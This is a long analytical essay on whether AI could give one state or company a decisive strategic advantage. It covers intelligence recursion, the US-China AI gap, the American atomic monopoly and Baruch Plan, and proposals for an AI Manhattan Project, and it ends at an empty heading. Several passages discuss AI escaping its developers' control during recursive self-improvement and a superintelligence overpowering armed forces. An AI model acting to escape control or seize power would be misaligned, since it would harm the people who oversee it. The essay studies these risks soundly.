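Superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has yet imagined, so a list of known weapons cannot settle whether AI could give one side a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, and suggest that its sole owner might overwhelm rivals as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Technology only partly explains that conquest, since Hernán Cortés also had tens of thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders.

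To turn a design into a weapon, a state or company has to test it, obtain the materials, build the factories and train the people or machines that will use it. AI could shorten each step, and robots could eventually do much of the work, but existing factories would have to build the first robots. Weapons made mostly of software would be ready sooner than those that need fleets or satellites.

Economic growth would be slower still but could support everything else. If AI can do most jobs, a country with more AI chips has in effect a larger workforce. If two rivals' economies start out equal, and the leader's grows by 20 per cent a year while the other's grows by 3 per cent, the leader's will be about 4.6 times as large after ten years. The leader could then afford far more sensors, interceptors and weapons. But wealth alone does not cancel deterrence. North Korea's economy is less than 1 per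 cent the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons still make attacking it very dangerous. Ten years would also give a rival time to expand its arsenal, negotiate a deal or attack.

### How a lead of months could become a lead of years

These obstacles are most serious for a leader whose technology is only slightly better than its rivals'. Fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors (an "intelligence recursion"), might produce a much larger gap.

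Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which together can do as much work as a million human researchers. Even if this sped up AI development only tenfold, rather than a millionfold, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a decade of progress would fit into one year.

Suppose recursive self-improvement speeds up AI development tenfold, and the leader begins it six months before its rival. Once the rival has sped up tenfold too, it is still six months behind, but the gap between their systems is now as large as five years of development at the old pace would have produced. That is somewhat more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and the models of late 2026.

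The advantage would be temporary if progress ran into a limit. Suppose recursive self-improvement stops after yielding ten years' worth of progress. The leader reaches the limit after a year, and the rival catches up six months later. Six months might be long enough for a devastating cyberattack, but probably not for building a worldwide system to track submarines. For a longer lead, the leader would need either faster self-improvement or a way to stop its rival from completing the process.

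The need to run experiments is the main reason to doubt a tenfold speed-up. Training and testing AI models takes computing power, and thinking faster does not create more chips. If a tenth of research time goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast researchers can make the whole process only ten times faster. If experiments take half the time, the limit is twice as fast. Better researchers might need fewer experiments, so this share could fall.

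The leader would also have to keep control of the AI it built. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control highly likely if people have AI improve itself at full speed with today's safeguards. If that happened, no state would have gained an advantage. They fear that officials might accept a risk of losing control above 10 per cent to avoid falling behind. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before the first atomic test.

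### Is AI research already accelerating?

In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of how well its models predict unseen text before further training. Developers call the error in these predictions "pretraining loss". Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss on a set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

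The early stages of a recursion might look like this, but so might an ordinary recovery from delay. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum writer gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of human research all at once. If so, the steep slope should not last. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model that predicts OpenAI's code better may be a better researcher, but its loss does not measure whether it could find a submarine.

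More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that AI labour has already made research about twice as fast without being held back by a shortage of computing power. In a recursive loop, more capable AI would supply more research labour, which would increase total research effort, which would produce more capable AI. Davidson now thinks the first of these links is much stronger than before, but still finds it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later.

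Anthropic's speed-up may simply be a one-off boost that OpenAI received earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running forum thread, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. For tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks gave lengths 33 times what OpenAI saw internally and 41 times what Google saw.

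The evidence makes it credible that AI could substantially speed up AI research, but it does not yet show that AI improving AI would become a self-sustaining cycle. If research went twice as fast, a six-month lead would be worth only a year of progress at the original pace.

### The gap between the United States and China

A small lead could matter a great deal if recursive self-improvement began, so the size of the present gap is important. Estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on copying took effect. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a lower estimate from Mozilla for models that anyone can download. The state-owned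 newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the performance gap at around 3 per cent. That percentage is hard to convert into time or military value, and comparisons of public models leave out any that each side has not released.

The gap between American and Chinese models might also change if American companies acted differently. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). A follower that relies on distillation will find it easy to stay close behind the leader but harder to overtake it. The follower might also fall behind suddenly if the leader stopped releasing its best models and used them only for its own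 research.

Theft could close the gap even faster. A model is a file, and a spy who copied it would give a rival in one day what had taken the leader years to develop. The rival would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run 1,000 copies to the leader's 10,000. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, and research that finds China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Chips may therefore preserve an American lead better than secrecy. But the leading chip factories are in Taiwan, where a war could cut off supply to both sides.

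### When a company is in front

Private companies, not the US government, build the strongest American models. A company that began recursive self-improvement in its own datacentres might notice its growing lead before any government did. It could also hack on a large scale, earn enormous profits or use its models to influence politics. The cost of AISI's test runs suggests that such hacking would not require a government's budget.

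A company would have much more trouble gaining a strategic monopoly than a state would. It has no navy to hunt submarines and no nuclear weapons, and it could hardly build a missile defence system in secret. A superintelligent AI might overcome these limits by designing new weapons, controlling robots or persuading officials to cooperate. Until it did, the company would depend on its host state for electricity, access to chips and protection from foreign attack. Police could enter its datacentres, and a government could take it over.

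That leverage could weaken if the government's armed forces and cyberdefences came to rely on the company's AI, because shutting the company down would then damage the government's own defences. The government might also learn of a breakthrough too late, particularly since the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The host government therefore faces a domestic version of the commitment problem. If it expects the company to become too powerful to control, it has a reason to take the company over early, and the company has a reason to hide its progress.

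Foreign rivals might see little difference between a company's lead in AI and its government's. An American company could promise never to give its most powerful models to the Pentagon, but the US government could legally compel it to break that promise, and could not easily prove that it had no secret access. Chinese companies would have the same difficulty reassuring Americans. A rival might therefore prepare to sabotage a private project for the same reasons as a public one. Under Bostrom's open global investment model, foreigners could own shares in the company, which would give them part of the profits and some influence, but the host government could still seize the datacentres.

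## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States is the only country to have held a nuclear monopoly, which lasted from its first atomic test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. In that period, people in and around the American and British governments proposed most of the options that might now tempt a leader in AI. Some wanted to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before it had the bomb. Others wanted to stay ahead for as long as possible, and still others wanted to hand the technology to an international authority. The United States never attacked. It offered to give up its bombs on terms that the Soviet Union refused, and it kept building them during the negotiations.

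### A monopoly with very few bombs

The American arsenal was tiny at first. The official figures are in the US Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, but still only 235 weapons by 1949.

| Year | Bombs (official count) | Total explosive power (megatons) | Bombs (higher count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
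| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

By the official count, the entire American stockpile in 1949 had less than a third of the explosive power of the Castle Bravo test five years later.

American war planners did not know how few atomic bombs the United States had. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a plan they drew up in January 1946 to attack 17 Soviet cities using 98 bombs, with another 98 in reserve. The country had nine bombs by the end of that year, enough for one city at the planned rate of nearly six per city. None of the airbases in the plan had the pits that crews needed to load the bombs. Secrecy was so strict that even President Harry Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told him how many bombs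 there were.

Even after the United States had built more bombs, a committee of officers told the Joint Chiefs of Staff in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army still had about 175 divisions, and American planners expected it to overrun Europe and parts of Asia and hold them for at least a year. Even without nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union could therefore respond to an American first strike by invading Western Europe and so inflict unacceptable damage.

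The bomb was not much use in diplomacy either. Secretary of State James Byrnes had expected it to make the Soviets more pliable, but by the end of 1945 he had concluded that it did not. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when the United States had several dozen bombs and the Soviet Union had none. The atomic monopoly therefore fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

### Misjudging how long it would last

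General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and one month after the first American test.

Groves based his estimate largely on the supply of uranium. He was trying to buy up the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that a trust set up by the United States and its allies controlled 97 per cent of output. He thought the Soviets had only low-grade ore they could not exploit quickly. But the buying programme was secret, so few people could check his reasoning. Secrecy rules also kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard, who disagreed with him, from speaking freely. Groves won arguments by pointing out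 that his opponents did not know what he knew. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

American intelligence gave no warning of the Soviet test, according to a War on the Rocks review of a history of atomic espionage. An American aircraft detected radioactive debris a few days later, and Truman announced the test on 23 September 1949. Spies in the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviet programme, but Bostrom reports that it would have succeeded without them within another year or two.

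### The advocates of preventive war

The case for attacking the Soviet Union rested on the commitment problem that Fearon later formalised, with the Soviets as the rising power. The idea of preventive war was widespread in the American armed forces, but the historian Gentile finds that leaders were often "cryptic" about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first.

Zaidi and Dafoe list the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the two acceptable outcomes were an enforceable world agreement outlawing atomic weapons and "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its dependable allies. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), George Eliot, a military analyst outside government, wanted the United States to give the Soviet Union a choice between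 accepting international control and having its atomic plants bombed.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, is the most quoted advocate of preventive war. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quoted him as asking why, if others proposed to bomb the Russians tomorrow, they should not do it today, and why, if they proposed five o'clock, they should not do it at one. The remark fits his known views, but it is an undated quip printed after his death, so it is poor evidence of what he advised officials to do.

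Accounts differ on what the philosopher Bertrand Russell advocated. An audience member at one of his speeches recalled him concluding that America should launch a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb, since a later war would be infinitely more devastating. Blackwell, in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, instead describes Russell's proposal as the threat of war. Russell denied for years that he had supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he said that he had and that he did not repent of it. He explained that he had wanted to put great pressure on Moscow to accept the American plan for international control, and had thought war might be necessary if Moscow kept refusing.

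Russell's own account is probably closer to the truth than one listener's memory, because it fits his larger aim of a world government that would make another world war impossible. But the difference between threatening an attack and advocating one is smaller than it looks. A threat is useful only if the other side believes it, and Blackwell accepts that Russell would have been prepared to carry his out. A threat does give the other side a way to avoid the attack, but Soviet leaders would have taken it only if they trusted the United States not to exploit them once they had given up their own programme, which is the commitment problem again with the roles reversed.

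### Why Washington did not attack

According to Blackwell, the political scientist Quester argues in *Nuclear Monopoly* that the United States refrained from attacking when nobody could retaliate with nuclear weapons because a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house think tank, likewise gives moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason. It also cites the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, so the West could contain him without fighting.

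American leaders had burned Japanese cities only a few years before, so the aversion was to starting a war rather than to killing civilians. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that the United States had few bombs, had demobilised most of its army and did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were. These obstacles make it hard to tell how much the aversion mattered, because a government that expects an attack to fail has reason to hold back even without moral scruples.

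The years after 1949 offer a partial test, because the arsenal then grew quickly, to 841 weapons by 1952. In "A 'Wasting Asset'", a study of American strategy from 1949 to 1954, the historian Marc Trachtenberg finds that talk of preventive war reached surprisingly high levels of government. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace. The administration disowned the speech, and Truman then told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's strategy paper of April 1950, had already rejected preventive war on practical as well as moral grounds. It judged that the United States could deliver "a powerful blow" but that this would not make the Kremlin surrender.

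Better capabilities therefore did not lead to an attack, which supports Quester's explanation. But the Soviet Union was acquiring its own bombs over the same years, which gave Washington a new reason for caution as its earlier reasons weakened.

American officials also felt less urgency before 1949 than it may seem in hindsight. In the earlier example of a shift in power, B attacked because it knew its chance of winning would collapse the next year, whereas American officials expected their advantage to last for many years. In 1947 James Forrestal, the defense secretary, called the years of monopoly "our years of opportunity", by which he meant an opportunity to rebuild allied economies while the bomb kept the Soviet Union in check. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible news of Soviet progress could have become a focus for war. If so, poor intelligence about the Soviet program helped keep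 the peace, and an inspector's accurate report in 1948 might have endangered it.

Even after a successful attack, Soviet scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, so the United States would have had to occupy the country, inspect it indefinitely or attack again. Quester judges that preventive war would have been far from a permanent solution. Russell's solution was a world government, and the United States was meanwhile proposing a more limited step in that direction.

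### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. Churchill responded that Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes". Hiroshima made officials more willing to discuss international control. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and in January 1946 Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, and Lilienthal to prepare an American position. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the work and finished in March.

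Oppenheimer's group did not believe inspectors could police national atomic programmes. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and carry out every activity that could contribute to a weapon. Countries could run power reactors under licence, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. The United States would transfer its plants and materials in stages and give up its bombs only at the end.

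The authority would also spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance". If the agreement broke down and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would start far ahead of the others. This addressed the first-strike problem directly by reducing what any state could gain by cheating first. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

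The plan's weak point was that it relied on denaturing, a technique nobody had, to separate safe uses of atomic energy from dangerous ones. Oppenheimer's group admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the process, and other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical. Denaturing has never worked as the planners hoped.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal, and rewrote it in four ways:

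- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which might include atomic attack.
- No permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment.
- A survey of Soviet uranium and other resources would come first, before the United States revealed anything comparable.
- Private companies, rather than the authority, would do much of the mining and refining.

Baruch presented the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. He began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

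Five days later, Andrei Gromyko made a Soviet counterproposal that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. This would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, whereas the American plan would have exposed the Soviet programme while the United States was still making bombs.

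Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch, he said, was asking it to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue. The survey would also have given American bomber crews a list of targets, which was what they most lacked. If the United States had then abandoned the agreement, the Soviet Union would have been easier to attack than before it signed.

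The UN Atomic Energy Commission held 82 meetings in 28 weeks, by Time magazine's count. On 30 December 1946 it approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko complained that the new rules on the veto would rewrite the UN Charter and that the prohibition of atomic weapons should come first, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948, but the vote did not break the deadlock, and the commission was defunct by 1952.

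### Why the plan failed

Critics at the time blamed Baruch. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had spent months fighting over the veto and had praised his position so highly in public that he could not easily retreat. On this view, a negotiator who had kept to Oppenheimer's version might have done better.

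The evidence about Stalin makes this doubtful. After August 1945 he committed fully to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think agreement was possible or even desirable.

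American support was thin too. Many officials expected the United States to stay ahead for years, so they saw little to gain from a deal, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly so that Moscow would take the blame for failure. News of Soviet atomic spies in February had turned the public against sharing anything. Public opinion had already been confused in September 1945, when about 70 per cent of Americans wanted to keep the secret of the bomb but 90 per cent thought other countries would soon build one anyway.

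Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several sufficient causes, and that better policymaking would probably not have prevented it. Their most important reason would apply to any leaders. Only inspections thorough enough to expose the Soviet Union to attack would have reassured Washington. A different Soviet leader or a more equal balance of forces might have eased this problem, but it is hard to see how a different American envoy could have.

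Still, because Baruch's changes put Soviet disclosure first, nobody learned how Stalin would have responded to an offer that exposed both sides equally. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. The creation of the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 supports this. But such limited measures did not stop the arms race that the Baruch Plan was meant to prevent, and by 1959 the superpowers had more than 10,000 warheads.

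### What carries over to AI

Groves's mistake could easily happen again. The people who know most about a secret AI project may also be the most attached to its lead, and secrecy would protect their estimates from criticism.

For a few years, the United States had too few bombs to use its monopoly. A lead in AI might not involve such a delay, because a developer can copy a finished model, whereas the United States had to make plutonium and enriched uranium for each new weapon. But today's main rivals already have nuclear arsenals, which are a much stronger deterrent than the Soviet army was in 1948. A leader in AI would have to overcome that deterrent to reach even the position that Truman declined to exploit.

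Moral restraint may also be weaker with advanced AI. In Quester's account, the United States, as a democracy, was unwilling to destroy cities without provocation. Officials who could disable a rival's forces or datacentres with software, and expected few deaths, would have less moral reason to hold back. Governments have since attacked other countries' nuclear programmes with sabotage and limited air strikes.

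Aircraft can collect debris from an atomic test, but an AI system that has begun to design its successors leaves no comparable evidence, so a rival might not know whether the shift in power was years away or already under way. In 1949, similar uncertainty encouraged patience because American officials assumed they had time. A government that assumed it had little time could attack a project that was far from succeeding.

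International control of AI faces other obstacles that Baruch did not. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state has a secure second strike, while AI has no obvious level at which a country could safely stop advancing. Atomic energy had little economic value in 1946, yet Oppenheimer's group could not separate its peaceful uses from its military ones. The same AI model may write commercial software and find flaws in a rival's defences. Governments in 1946 had just fought a world war and seen two cities destroyed, but AI has produced no such shock.

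Truman could offer to transfer the bomb plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge because the US government owned them. Private companies own today's AI datacentres and models, so an American president who made the same offer now would first have to buy them, regulate them or take them over.

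## Proposals for an American AI Manhattan Project

A national project is one way the US government could gain control of AI that private companies now own. Supporters of an AI Manhattan Project want the government to lead the effort to build AGI, finish before China does, and use that advantage to set rules for other countries. In 2024, a congressional commission made the idea its top recommendation less than six months after it appeared in an online essay.

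### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. In one of them, *The Project*, he predicts that a government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, the leading companies would merge their work more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

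Aschenbrenner thinks the companies might work for the government under contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so it would not have to nationalise them. He presents the project mainly as a forecast, and says it is inevitable but might go badly. He also recommends it, calling it the only sane option.

His main reason is security. He expects Chinese intelligence to make stealing AI models its top priority, and he doubts that any private company could prevent the theft without government help in vetting staff and guarding datacentres. He also thinks that a chief executive should not command superintelligence, just as one should not command a private nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies might all continue development even when their models looked unsafe.

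He says little about how to organise the project or restrain its leaders, beyond suggesting that the Senate should confirm key officials. He would model cooperation with allies on the wartime Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear research and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Other countries would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own.

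### The Commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress. Its 12 members unanimously approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and datacentre companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

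The recommendation gives no budget or timetable and does not mention loss of control. Its goal is also unclear. The Commission defines AGI as AI "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, but adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard.

Michael Kuiken, one of two commissioners who explained the idea to Axios in early 2025, said that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as he said the original Manhattan Project had. He also said that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. His comparison does not address ownership. If the companies owned the models, the president would have much less control over them than Truman had over the bomb plants.

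When asked whether people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He acknowledged risks and said the country would have to confront them along the way, but he did not say whether anyone could control AGI.

The Commission's evidence supports concern about Chinese competition more than it supports a crash programme. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, describes heavy Chinese spending on AI for economic and military purposes and notes that China built its own atomic bomb through a national project. But it finds that China was having "mixed success" in AI, while the United States led in models, cloud computing and advanced chips. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the report gives no evidence of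 this and hardly mentions AGI outside the recommendation.

### Why a lead might be worth having

Supporters of the project assume that somebody will build superintelligence and that the United States can affect only who builds it first. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with superintelligence could stay in power permanently, because robotic soldiers and police would never join a revolt. He wants a democracy to lead partly because he does not claim to know which values are right, and democracies leave more room to correct mistakes. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, also argues that the "Free World" should win the race, but warns that existential risks would remain for any winner.

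A lead could also give researchers time to work on safety. Suppose that during an intelligence recursion, American researchers find signs that the next system might escape their control, and they need six months to investigate. If they were two years ahead, they could pause and still have an 18-month lead, but if they were only two months ahead, the same pause would leave them four months behind. So even someone who worries more about loss of control than about China could want the United States to have a large lead.

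Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or more could be decisive even against nuclear powers. He illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and lost 292 people while killing at least 20,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missile launchers, so a lead large enough to win tank battles easily may still be too small to disarm a nuclear rival.

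He expects China to compete seriously once its leaders recognise what AGI could do. He wrote that China had added about as much electricity generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He estimated in 2024 that Chinese AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and he thought Chinese spies could easily steal American algorithms. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that his prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If AGI arrived later, there would be less reason to hurry, but the winner might still be able to dominate everyone else.

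Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty to avoid a race to superintelligence would be too easy to break. When the superpowers reduced their nuclear arsenals from the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. He considers a ban on superintelligence more like complete disarmament, because the first state to cheat could overpower the rest.

Aschenbrenner would instead offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept American-led rules on safety and proliferation. This runs into the commitment problem, because China would have to trust a promise that the United States would soon be strong enough to break. He accepts that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", and hopes that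 the deal would prevent a last-ditch attack. But China would have good reason to attack earlier, while the outcome was still in doubt.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the race to superintelligence and argue that those assumptions make racing self-defeating. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

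If both are true, China should see an American project as a threat to its existence. China would not need to start a nuclear war to stop the project. It might hope that a cyberattack, or a limited strike on datacentres and chip factories, would erase the American lead without provoking full retaliation.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

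- China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no rival to race.
- The United States might keep its project secret, but it would struggle to hide the construction, the electricity use, the chip orders and the movements of researchers.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

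Better security would preserve the United States' lead by stopping Chinese spies from stealing American models, but it would also give China more reason to attack. China has less need to attack if it can steal the models.

The argument about loss of control starts from the same assumptions. An AI system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also be beyond the control of the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it is more likely if superintelligence is decisive. Steady progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive lead probably requires very rapid progress. Methods that controlled one system might then fail on its much more capable successor before anyone had found better ones.

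Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier. The project could therefore end democracy in the United States, even though it was meant to protect democracy from dictators.

The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that the United States has no reason to race a rival that has not yet recognized the danger of AGI. The United States might want to build a lead before the rival recognizes it. China could also understand the danger and still not attack, because it could not be sure that a strike on American soil would stay limited. But the United States would struggle to build a lead quietly if Congress had publicly launched a race to AGI.

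### Would each side race anyway?

A government might accept all these dangers and still race. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous, so it prefers to build. But if the project also had a 15 per cent chance of provoking an equally disastrous war, the total risk of building would be about 24 per cent (1 − 0.90 × 0.85), and holding back would be safer.

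In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assign payoffs to two rivals choosing whether to race. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and then revise the payoffs as their argument proceeds. The last column below follows from their payoffs if neither side's choice affects the other's.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | You race alone | Both race | You alone hold back | When holding back is better |
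|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Doubt that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never; equal if the rival is certain to hold back |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | If the rival's chance of holding back is above one in three |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters. The table still shows that the dangers of racing do not by themselves make restraint the better choice. By the third row they no longer count racing as the dominant choice, but a government with any doubt about its rival would still do better by racing. Restraint becomes the better choice only once cooperation makes mutual restraint better than winning alone. They and Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer restraint but each will race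 if it expects the other to.

Holding back looks better if it makes the rival more likely to hold back too. Suppose the rival has an 80 per cent chance of holding back if you do, but only 20 per cent if you race. In the third row, holding back is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this influence is real, because a state that races persuades its rivals that they have to race too. They take no position on what a government should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

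They also question how much a lead would improve safety. Supporters of racing point out that researchers need advanced models to study, and that AI may eventually do much of the safety research itself. But if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping when a model fails them. And research on controlling AI would not stop a government from misusing it or a rival from starting a preventive war.

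Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate. A state with AI at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The trailing state could also stay close by stealing models. They rate AI companies' computer security at two or three on a five-point scale, where five would stop the best-resourced state spies. If they are right, a preventive war is less likely, because a rival that can keep up has less reason to attack. Racing would then be less dangerous, but winning would also bring a smaller advantage.

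### The possible outcomes of a project

An American project would have to get through several steps to succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, includes a tree of possible outcomes that branches on whether the United States outpaces China, avoids sabotage, keeps control of an intelligence recursion and gets superintelligence or a superweapon from it. If each of these had a 70 per cent chance (an invented figure), all four would happen 24 per cent of the time.

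One scenario is particularly discouraging for supporters. The United States pulls ahead, nobody sabotages the project and people stay in control, but recursive self-improvement does not produce a superintelligence or a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation, so the United States suffers the diplomatic consequences of seeking dominance without obtaining it.

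Hendrycks and colleagues judge that the typical outcome of such a project would be extreme escalation, and the worst would be the death of everyone. They imagine the project as a compound in the American desert that would be easy to see from space and to attack, and they expect that many of the best researchers there would have to be Chinese nationals. A project spread over existing datacentres would be harder to destroy, but harder to keep secret and secure. Their judgement about escalation assumes that China would be able and willing to act in time, as does their own proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction.

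### How defenders can reply

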